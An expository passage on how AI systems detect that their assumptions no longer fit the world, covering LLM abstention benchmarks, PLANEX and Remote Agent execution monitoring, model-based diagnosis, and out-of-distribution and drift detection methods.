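SaliTrap's requests are among those where the right response is to withhold a definite answer, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have unknown answers, some omit necessary information, and others rest on a false premise or outdated facts.

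Larger models did little better than small ones. More surprisingly, training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, which this training concentrates on. A plausible reason is that nearly every problem used in the training has an answer, so the model learns to keep going until it has one. Hay's advice to let the model think for longer may therefore help with the car wash, which has a right answer, but not with the funnel, which calls for an objection.

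The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. On SaliTrap, the most capable models of 2026 did best, so the finding about size may not apply to them.

Another 2025 paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' view that models fail to act on information they already have.

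### Is the knowledge suppressed, or is it shallow?

A rival explanation is that the model's knowledge was always shallow. On this view, the model has no stable picture of the situation and only associates certain words with certain answers, so its answer changes with the wording. Both explanations predict that a model will fail the car wash question but answer correctly when asked directly whether a car wash needs a car.

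The two explanations lead to different predictions when the hidden condition, that the car must be at the car wash, no longer applies. Suppose the user is going there to buy a gift card. Walking is now the sensible choice, and the short distance also favors it. A model that understands the errand but is distracted by distances should find this easy, while one that associates car washes with driving will still recommend driving.

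Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a test on this idea. It has 100 pairs of everyday choices, and the two versions in a pair differ by only a few words. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can carry home. Five people judged each version, and a pair went in only if the change reversed the action they preferred. Li and colleagues then scored each model by subtraction:

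`selectivity = rate when the condition applies − rate when it does not`

The rate is how often the model chooses the action that the condition would require, such as driving. A model that always recommends driving gets 100 minus 100, which is zero, although it would have a perfect score on a test like SaliTrap or the original car wash question, where the condition always applies. These are six of the eleven results:

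| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

All ten models acted as though the condition applied when it was absent more often than they missed it when it was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed it, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose as though the condition applied when it did not. Distraction by a short distance or a low price can't explain those 19 mistakes, because those cues favoured the right answer. The figures for people somewhat overstate their performance, because the same people's judgements determined which pairs were included.

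Distraction still affected the answers in one group of questions. When an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, the models answered correctly only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent or more in every other group. They recommended driving less than half the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Li and colleagues also measured how the hidden condition and the distance combine. For seven models whose internal weights are public, they calculated how probable the model considered each answer as they moved the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The score was:

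`score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)`

A score above zero means the model favours walking. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. Instead, all seven models' scores for the car wash fell with distance much as their scores for coffee did, but from a lower starting point. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, the only model whose score was below zero at every distance.

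At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, where a positive score favours walking. GPT-OSS-120B scored +0.9 and −2.1. Changing the errand from coffee to the car wash lowered the score by about the same amount in both models, 3.5 and 3.0. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right and Qwen3-32B got it wrong because GPT-OSS-120B had hardly any preference for walking to begin with. Qwen3-32B did not favour driving to the car wash until it was 2 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B's correct preference was fragile, since it recommended driving only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's trial, with slightly different wording and a written justification.

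These measurements support a position between the two explanations. The errand moved every model towards driving, so the need for the car does affect their choices. But it is one consideration among several, and a strong enough preference for walking outweighs it. "Suppressed" suggests a sound rule that would take over if the distractions were removed, and the mistakes on questions like the gift-card one count against that. "Shallow" fits those mistakes better, but it understates the ability of models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which changed its choice correctly in 88 of the 100 pairs when only a few words changed.

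DeepSeek V4 Pro's results also show how much depends on what the user asks for. When Li and colleagues asked it to choose between two actions, it had the highest selectivity of the ten models, slightly above the people's. But it avoided only 14.4 per cent of the traps in SaliTrap, where Wu and colleagues asked it for a calculation. It had to raise the objection unprompted, and the requests had been selected because their traps were hard to notice. The gap between the two results is easier to explain if the model often has the relevant knowledge but the request doesn't prompt it to use that knowledge.

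The results also cast doubt on whether prompting can fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models, including one to list the conditions that the goal depends on. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by four points. A further instruction, to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek-R1 treat absent conditions as if they applied in about 43 per cent of cases, up from 12 per cent. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake when marking other models' answers. When its instructions mentioned the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the condition did not apply.

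SaliTrap can't measure this side effect because all of its requests are impossible. The instruction that more than doubled GLM-5.1's score may have made the model better at detecting impossible requests, or it may have made the model more likely to object to any request. Adding matching tasks that are possible, such as one with the sand in a bucket instead of a funnel, would distinguish these explanations.

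## How can a program that plans notice that its plan no longer fits the world?

An agent that walks to a car wash without its car can still discover the mistake on arrival, if something makes it compare what it finds with what its plan requires. Researchers call this comparison execution monitoring. Some of the first programs to do it controlled Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* argues that a robot must monitor its plan when its software cannot fully model its surroundings. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described an early version of PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's plans, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described a more flexible one.

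### Which facts the rest of the plan needs

The robot's planner, STRIPS, described each action in three parts. The precondition gives the facts that must be true beforehand, the add list gives the facts the action makes true, and the delete list gives the facts it makes false. For the robot to push a box through a door, for example, both must be in the same room, and the door must lead from that room to the next. STRIPS then deletes the old locations of the robot and the box and adds the new ones. Any fact not on the delete list stays as it was, so the designer doesn't have to write frame axioms.

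Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to bring a box from room 3 to room 2. Door A joins rooms 1 and 2, door B joins rooms 2 and 3, and the robot can only use open doors. PLANEX stores the plan in a triangle table, which shows the facts each step needs and where they come from:

| | True from the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 | Made true by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go to room 2 | Robot in room 1, door A open | | | |
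| Step 2: go to room 3 | Door B open | Robot in room 2 | | |
| Step 3: push the box to room 2 | Door B open, box in room 3 | | Robot in room 3 | |
| Goal | | | | Box in room 2 |

Before a given step, the rest of the plan needs the conditions in that step's row and every row below it, except those the remaining steps will make true themselves. Before step 2, the plan no longer needs door A, but it does need the robot in room 2, door B open and the box in room 3.

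After every action, PLANEX checks these sets of facts, starting with the goal and working backwards. When it finds a set whose facts are all true, it carries out that set's step, or stops if the set is the goal. If no set is entirely true, STRIPS has to make a new plan.

Suppose that as the robot reaches room 2, someone carries the box past it into room 1, and the robot records the new location. The box is no longer in room 3, but the next step is still possible because the robot is in room 2 and door B is open. A monitor that checked only the next step would send the robot to room 3 for nothing. PLANEX finds that no set is true. The goal requires the box in room 2, continuing from step 3 requires the robot in room 3, continuing from step 2 requires the box in room 3, and starting again requires the robot in room 1. STRIPS therefore makes a new plan before the robot moves again.

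The same check covers other surprises. If the person puts the box down in room 2, the goal is already true and the robot stops. If the robot's wheels slip in the doorway and it doesn't reach room 3, the facts step 2 requires are still true, so it tries that step again. If door A swings shut behind it, PLANEX continues with the plan, because no remaining step uses door A. PLANEX responds to a change only if the rest of the plan depends on it, which prevents many of the false alarms that reacting to every failed prediction would cause.

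Making a whole new plan after each action would have avoided many of these problems, but Fikes and colleagues considered it too inefficient. Instead, they made each plan more general by replacing particular rooms and boxes with variables wherever the plan still worked. If the robot finds the door to its target room locked, PLANEX may reuse part of the plan to go through another room. In an imagined example, a robot can't push its box under a window because another box is already there, so PLANEX uses that box as the one to climb on.

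PLANEX does not work out why a step failed. If the box jams in the doorway, the facts required for step 3 are still true, so a robot following this rule alone would push again after every failure. A better response depends on whether the box is too wide, something is blocking it, or a wheel has stopped turning.

### Finding the faulty part

In 1987 Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published general methods for working out which parts of a machine have failed. The methods need a logical description of how the system works, a list of its components, and an observation. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make the observation consistent with the description if all the other components work. Every component in the set must be necessary, so that leaving any one out would make the observation and the description inconsistent again.

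A torch with a battery, a switch and a lamp makes a simple example. The predicate `ab` means "abnormal", as it did for birds that cannot fly:

`¬ab(battery) → live(battery)`

`¬ab(switch) ∧ closed(switch) ∧ live(battery) → live(lamp)`

`¬ab(lamp) ∧ live(lamp) → lit(lamp)`

A working battery supplies a voltage, a working switch passes it to the lamp when closed, and a working lamp lights when it receives the voltage. Someone closes the switch, and the lamp stays dark. If all three parts work, these rules imply that the lamp is lit, which contradicts the observation. Assuming any one part is faulty removes the contradiction, so there are three diagnoses. The battery and the lamp might both be faulty, but that pair does not count as a diagnosis because either fault alone would explain the dark lamp.

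Measurements narrow the possibilities. Each row of this table adds an observation to those above it:

| Observation | Remaining diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The switch is closed and the lamp is dark | Battery, switch or lamp |
| There is a voltage at the battery | Switch or lamp |
| There is no voltage at the lamp | Switch |

Once someone has measured a voltage at the battery, a battery fault alone can no longer explain why the lamp is dark, because a working switch and lamp would then produce light. If the switch is broken and the lamp has also burnt out, the method will not reveal the burnt-out lamp until someone repairs the switch, because a single fault explains everything observed so far.

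A program can't try every set of components in a large machine, because 50 components have about a million billion subsets. Programs therefore look for conflicts, which are groups of components that cannot all be working. In the torch, the lamp is dark, so the battery, switch and lamp form a conflict. A normal voltage at the battery narrows the conflict to the switch and the lamp. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict.

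The three rules describe only how working parts behave. The method can therefore attribute a failure to the switch even if no designer foresaw that kind of failure, but it cannot determine how the switch failed or whether pressing it again would help.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control several systems of the spacecraft Deep Space 1, including its ion engine and camera, for about 35 hours over two sessions. Ground staff could give it goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, instead of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's three parts. A planner turned the goals into a plan, an executive carried out the plan by issuing commands, and a program called Livingstone identified faults and proposed repairs.

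Livingstone built on the method of de Kleer and Williams. Its model listed the possible states of each component, including faulty ones. A switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. The model also included sensors as components that could fail. When the executive sent a command, Livingstone predicted in rough terms what the sensors should report. If they reported something else, it searched for the most likely combination of states that fitted the readings. If current still flowed after a command to turn a switch off, the switch might still be on, and Livingstone might propose sending the command again. Nearly every component also had an "unknown" state consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could report failures that matched none of the listed faults.

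The team could not count on anything breaking during the experiment, so it simulated four faults by feeding in false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the laboratory that managed the mission, describes how the program handled them:

| Date | Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that left the camera on |
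| 21 May | Failed electronics unit | Reactivated the unit |
| 21 May | Failed sensor | Blamed the sensor, not the device it was measuring |
| 21 May | Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

The thruster fault shows that a diagnosis can be incomplete and still be useful. Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation only that one of two valves was stuck closed. That was enough, because the same change of control mode would deal with either fault.

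A real fault in Remote Agent's own software interrupted the experiment. On the morning of 18 May, the program failed to shut down the ion engine when it should have. According to a status report reprinted in Space Daily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the experiment team detected the problem. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other to signal.

In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the error by comparing it to one of the same form that they had found in another part of the executive in 1997. A process checks whether anything has changed, and if nothing has, it goes idle until a signal wakes it. If a change occurs between the check and going idle, the signal comes too early and the process misses it. They had found the 1997 error with a model checker, a program that tries every possible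 order of events in a simplified version of the code. In ordinary testing, a change rarely happens to fall in such a short gap. The deadlock had not appeared in over 300 hours of testing on one ground system, and JPL counts about 3,000 runs on Earth without it.

Livingstone's model represented hardware such as switches, valves, thrusters and sensors. It had no component for the executive's processes, so even the "unknown" state did not help here.

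The official accounts differ on how the team found the cause. The press release quotes a scientist who says Remote Agent provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. Bernard and colleagues describe engineers working from the messages the program had sent to Earth and using low-level commands to get more information. The second account is easier to believe, because Livingstone's model contained nothing that Livingstone could have used to derive such a list. The engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers did not install it because it had not been tested enough.

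Another real problem occurred on 21 May, when a reading from the ion engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent. This made the program's estimate of the engine's state wrong but did no harm. The team already knew that lost messages could cause such errors, and resending the readings at regular intervals could have prevented this one.

NASA reported that the experiment met all its objectives, including showing that the program could recover from simulated faults. But the designers had included those four kinds of fault in the model. People found the two real problems, which the model didn't cover.

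### Repairing the model as well as the plan

When Livingstone concluded that the camera was stuck on, the planner changed the plan, but the model of how cameras and switches behave stayed the same. Changing only the plan is enough when a single part breaks, but not when the world changes in a lasting way. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) lists four parts an agent needs in an open world: performance, monitoring, diagnosis and repair.

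His example is an underwater vehicle that works well near the coast and then enters a region with strong currents and unfamiliar plants and predators. The performance part carries out the mission, such as collecting objects. The monitoring part compares observations with expectations and may detect that the vehicle keeps veering to the right. The diagnostic part generates possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and selects one. The repair part then corrects the faulty knowledge, for instance by making the steering account for currents.

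PLANEX could carry out and monitor a plan, and Remote Agent could also diagnose faulty components, but neither could revise its general description of how things work. Langley similarly argues that model-based diagnosis as a whole deals with specific cases rather than general models. He considers eight lines of research relevant to the problem, but thinks none is sufficient alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, might need millions of attempts, which is impractical for a vehicle without a simulator to practise in.

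Langley also suggests that some changes should be easier to recover from than others. A change in the thickness of all the water would do more damage than a local change, but the agent would find evidence of it everywhere and so could correct its model sooner. He offers this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

### How many failures make a change?

An agent that revises its own rules must decide when a failed prediction means that a rule is false. WorldCloner, the agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, waits for the same rule to fail twice in a row. It learns its rules from experience, and each rule consists of conditions, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent has the yellow key, is in front of a locked door and performs "unlock", the door becomes unlocked. The agent stores numerical conditions as ranges, and widens a range when the same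 action has the same effect at a value outside it. After training, it stops learning and only checks its predictions.

If the experimenters change the lock so that only a blue key fits, using "unlock" with the yellow key does nothing. After the second failure, the agent starts learning again, and it can correct a rule from a single observation. Changing its behaviour takes far longer. In tests with this change, WorldCloner needed about 980,000 steps to come within 5 per cent of its eventual performance. A similar agent without the rules needed 2.25 million, and one that used a neural network to model the world needed 530,000 but far more computation.

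A calculation shows what waiting for more failures would do. If a prediction fails with probability *q* each time, independently of the other times, the average number of uses until *n* failures occur in a row is:

`1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁿ`

Suppose a true rule fails by chance once in 20 uses, perhaps because a lock sometimes sticks. The table compares the average time to a false alarm with the delay in detecting a real change:

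| *n* | Uses until a false alarm | Delay if the rule now always fails | Delay if it now fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 420 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | about 3.4 million | 5 | 62 |

Raising *n* from two to three makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays the detection of a complete failure by only one use. The added delay is longer when a change makes a rule fail only some of the time. Statistical detectors that add up evidence over many trials can handle such cases better. No single value of *n* suits every rule, because a robot can safely try the wrong key five times, but driving over a ledge once may destroy it.

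In practice, failures are often not independent. Dirt on a camera lens can spoil many readings in a row, which would make false alarms much more common than in the table. Nothing happened by chance in WorldCloner's test worlds, so a threshold of one might have worked just as well there. A designer therefore can't use those tests to choose a threshold for other settings.

### Changes that the model leaves out

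All these monitors can check only what their models represent. If someone had moved the box while Shakey was in another room, the robot's model would still have placed it in room 3, and PLANEX would have continued with the plan. A sensor has to detect the change, and something has to translate its signal into facts the monitor can use. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a later planning system that assumes this translation has already been done.

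A gap in the model can also produce a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the torch has a broken wire between the switch and the lamp. There is a voltage at the battery and none at the lamp, as there would be with a faulty switch. The list of components doesn't include the wire, so the only diagnosis is a faulty switch. If the owner fits a new switch and measures again, the method will diagnose a fault in the new one too.

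An agent may miss even a change that its model could represent if it never encounters that change. In one test of WorldCloner, deadly lava became harmless, which opened a shortcut to the goal. WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react, because its old route avoided the lava and still worked. The agent with the neural world model never found the shortcut.

Designers can add the wire to the list of components, but they cannot list everything that might go wrong, just as they could not list every reason a boat might fail to cross a river. Checking results does not require such a list. The Deep Space 1 team noticed the deadlock because the engine was still running when it should have shut down, which they could see without knowing anything about the software's processes. Remote Agent's executive also kept track of deadlines, but the deadlock had blocked the executive itself.

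## How can a trained model tell that its data have changed?

PLANEX and Livingstone compared the world with descriptions that people had written. A model trained on examples has no such description to check against. Its main built-in assumption is that new inputs will resemble its training data, and an ordinary classifier does not test this.

In his talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024), a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, describes a classifier his group built to identify stream insects, which show how healthy a stream is. They trained it on photographs of 54 kinds, with about 100 specimens of each, and it was right about 90 per cent of the time. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. The classifier could only label each of these as one of the 54 kinds. In 2011 the group estimated that a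 detector for anything outside those kinds would miss 20 per cent of the unfamiliar items and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the familiar ones. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem.

A program that sorts such photographs could have to judge whether a single photograph is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that the training data did not contain. It could also have to judge whether the whole stream of photographs has shifted since training, perhaps because of a new camera or a different season. For this second task it can use hundreds of photographs, so it can detect differences too small to mean anything in a single one, just as many rolls can reveal the biased die in Monopoly.

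### Softmax and energy

A classifier's last step produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *f* into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities:

`p(k) = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)`

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these numbers as a measure of familiarity:

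`softmax score = max_k p(k)`

A classifier tends to spread its probability over several classes when an input is strange, so a low top probability can suggest that the input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the top probability is misleading on its own, because networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers and to images unlike their training data. It is still useful for ranking inputs, since familiar ones tend to score higher.

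Softmax also discards information. It depends only on the differences between the logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The energy score keeps what softmax loses:

`energy = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)`

Low energy suggests a familiar input. Here are two invented cases for a classifier with three classes:

| Image | Logits for dog, cat and horse | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
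| A dog | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | −9.0 |
| A house number | 4, −3, −4 | 0.999 | −4.0 |

The network responds much more weakly to the house number, but the gaps between the logits are the same, so only the energy differs. The two scores are linked by an identity:

`log(softmax score) = max_k f_k + energy`

The log of a model's highest softmax score is the sum of its top logit and its energy. A familiar input tends to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two effects partly cancel in the softmax score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19 for a familiar image, and a score of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11 for an unfamiliar image of a house number.

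### Distance from the training data

Other detectors use the features, the hundreds or thousands of numbers from which the network computes its logits. If the features of all the dog photographs form a cloud, an image far from every cloud is suspect. The Mahalanobis distance measures this while allowing for the shape of the cloud:

`distance = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)`

Here *z* holds the features of the new image, μ_k is the average for class *k*, and Σ measures how much the features vary within a class. Suppose two independent features of dog photographs have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image 5 units from the average along the first feature has a distance of 0.25, which is ordinary, while an image 5 units from the average along the second has a distance of 25.

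*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that this measure beat both plain distance and the softmax score for a network trained on small photographs in ten classes. The formula works best if each cloud has the bell shape of a normal distribution, though, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) reports a statistical test that rejected that shape. The method in that paper scales every set of features to length 1 and measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training image:

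`distance = ‖z − z_(k)‖`

This method makes no assumption about how the features of the training images are distributed, but the detector has to store those features and search them for every new input.

### Inputs close to the training data

Researchers usually compare detectors on two measures. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. If three familiar images score 1, 2 and 5 and two novel ones score 3 and 6, the novel image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the area is 83 per cent. The false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of novel ones. In the same example, catching both novel images means flagging everything that scores 3 or more,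 which includes one of the three familiar images.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. Their largest test used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These are some of the areas under the curve:

| Detector | Novel images close to the training data | Distant novel images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 76.0% | 85.2% |
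| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH removes part of the features and then computes an energy score. The energy score beats softmax on the distant images but not on the close ones, where the Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) had already identified that failure. Its relative version of the distance subtracts how far the image is from the training data as a whole, which leaves the class-specific part.

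Part of the gap between the columns comes from how the test was built. With 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not easily judge which novel images were close in meaning to the familiar ones, so they grouped the image sets by how hard they were to detect as novel. In their smaller tests they grouped the sets by content, and the gap was less consistent. With 100 familiar classes, the softmax score did slightly better on close images (80.3 per cent) than on distant ones (77.8).

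No method did best on every test. ASH led on ImageNet but scored 75.3 per cent on close images in the ten-class test, well below the 88.0 per cent for the plain softmax score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) found that simpler versions of a new detector matched the leading distance methods on ten classes but fell behind them on 100 and 200.

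*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) shows how hard it still is to detect novel images that closely resemble the training data. The team looked for such images inside ImageNet, where annotators had assigned every image to one of 1,000 classes, sometimes wrongly. For example, a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, was labelled "electric ray". The team found 655 images that belonged to none of the classes and tested 21 detectors on them and on older sets of novel images.

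Their measure runs the other way from the one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, and counted the novel images that passed too. The figures are therefore misses at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. For EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, the best detector on each set gave these results:

| Novel images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
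| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The table overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because nobody could pick the best of 21 after seeing the results. But the last set consists of images that once misled human annotators, so 65 per cent is not an estimate of how often a detector would miss everyday novelties.

### Why a new animal can look ordinary

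In one experiment that Dietterich describes, a network learned to sort small photographs into 80 classes and then received images from 20 other classes. Two standard distance-based detectors did no better than guessing at telling the new classes from the old. Using the largest logit as the score, without softmax, gave an area under the ROC curve of 72 per cent.

Dietterich and his colleague Guyer proposed an explanation. Training pushes the images of each known class away from the centre of the feature space. Images of unknown classes activate fewer of the learned features, so most of them stay near the centre and others land among the known classes, rather than lying far out as outliers. On this account, a network detects that an elephant is unfamiliar only because the elephant's head fails to activate features learned for other animals, not because of its trunk and tusks.

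Researchers tested this explanation by blurring the object in each picture and recording which features changed. A feature could respond to the presence of something on the object or to its absence, and could count for or against a class. Features that responded to something present and counted for the class contributed most of the top logit, as the explanation predicted.

A detector that checks for familiar features makes two kinds of error. It passes an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant, because the image still activates all the elephant features. It also raises a false alarm when an ordinary elephant is half hidden behind a tree, because the image activates too few of them. Better scoring formulas cannot fully fix the first error, because a network trained only to separate its known classes does not need to learn features for wings on elephants.

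### Adding up evidence in a stream

WorldCloner's count of failures starts again after every success. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, lets good results reduce the evidence without always erasing it. The program processes its data in batches and updates a running total *S* after each one:

`S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + error rate − expected rate − allowance)`

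It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. Suppose a classifier's expected error rate is 0.10, the allowance is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.10. After three ordinary batches, something changes and the error rate rises to 0.16:

| Batch | Error rate | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | +0.04 | 0.04 |
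| 5 | 0.16 | +0.04 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.16 | +0.04 | 0.12 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off at the third batch after the change. An intermittent fault that gave error rates of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.22 would also trigger it at the third batch, since the total would be 0.10, then 0.08, then 0.18.

The allowance determines which changes the test ignores. A lasting rise in the error rate to 0.12 adds nothing to the total on average, and a rise to 0.13 takes 11 batches to detect. A smaller allowance would catch these rises sooner but let random variation build up in the total. In batches of 100 inputs, an error rate of 0.10 typically varies by about 0.03 by chance. With 10,000 inputs per batch it varies by only 0.003, so the same settings would produce far fewer false alarms.

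An error rate also requires correct answers to compare with, and in many uses these arrive late or never. A two-sample test doesn't need them, because it compares recent inputs, or their energy scores, with an earlier reference set. Suppose the average energy of 100 recent images differs from that of 100 reference images by 0.8. The program pools all 200 scores, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and repeats the split 1,000 times. If only four of these splits produce a difference of 0.8 or more, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A test that runs often has to be strict, because an hourly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate gives more than one false alarm a day on average. With very large samples, the test will also detect differences too small to affect anyone.

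### Comparing predictions with and without the current image

An agent can predict the results of its actions and check those predictions, which gives it evidence that a classifier lacks. Its prediction error can measure surprise, as in the video tests, but the designer then has to choose a threshold. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that doesn't require this choice.

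A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe next. The main one in their experiments, DreamerV2, keeps a summary of the agent's history and turns each camera image into an internal description of the scene. The method has the network produce four versions of this description:

| Version | Uses the history | Uses the current image |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | Yes | Yes |
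| Prediction | Yes | No |
| Image alone | No | Yes |
| Blank guess | No | No |

Each version is a probability distribution over possible descriptions. The method measures how far the others are from the full description with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

`KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)`

The agent reports a novelty when:

`KL(full‖prediction) > KL(full‖blank guess) − KL(full‖image alone)`

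The left side is the surprise, or how much the current image changes the network's prediction from the history. The right side is how much closer a description based on the image alone comes to the full description than a blank guess does. In a familiar corridor, the left side might be 0.5 and the right side 6 − 2 = 4, so there is no alarm. If lava appears, the network can no longer predict the scene from the history, and it cannot interpret the image well either. The left side might rise to 5 while the right side falls to 6 − 5 = 1.

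In simulated games and robots, the method's false alarm rate was at most about 1 per cent. An earlier method, which feeds the errors of several predictors into cumulative sum tests, averaged 31 per cent in the Atari games and 28 per cent with the simulated robots, even after tuning. The new method detected invisible cars in Freeway almost at once. It did badly when the joints of a four-legged robot became stiffer or looser, taking about 90 to 113 steps to react, and its scores hardly differed between the changed world and the old one. The earlier method was much faster on some robot tasks, but its false alarm rate on one of them was 68 per cent.

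Another experiment disabled the goal in a small maze, so that reaching it did nothing. The agent often flagged the wrong thing as a change. In training it had always crossed the maze from left to right and had never needed to look back at the open door, so that view now counted as new. The detector's accuracy was 49 per cent, but it rose to 91 per cent when Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides of the maze. An agent thus detects departures from its own experience, which need not be changes in the world.

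### When foreign images look more likely than familiar ones

Training a generative model to estimate how probable each image is, then flagging the improbable ones, can fail completely, although it might seem more direct. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had learned from.

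An image can be highly probable under a generative model yet unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which is 1.5⁴⁰⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But anyone who saw it would conclude that the coin had changed. Each sequence with about 600 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that nearly every run produces one. A plain, nearly uniform image can be like the run of 1,000 heads. A detector can check for unusually high or low likelihoods, but an image unlike the training data may also have an ordinary likelihood. Zhang and colleagues left generative methods out of their comparison because these had not yet worked at the scale of ImageNet and generally did worse than methods built on classifiers.

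### What training data cannot settle

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings, no learning method can be sure to find a good detector from familiar data alone. One of their arguments concerns overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. For example, a sorting machine that only weighs fruit might learn from apples of 100 to 200 grams and then also receive pears of 180 to 300 grams. It should accept a 190-gram fruit as an apple if pears are rare but reject it if they are common. No single rule is best in both cases, and training on more apples would not help, because data without pears cannot show how common pears will be.

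A general guarantee is also impossible if novel inputs can follow any pattern. But Fang and colleagues also described conditions under which detection can be learned, and argued that some practical settings meet them. Anyone who claims that a detector will catch "anything unfamiliar" has to say which conditions make that possible, such as features on which familiar and novel inputs do not overlap.

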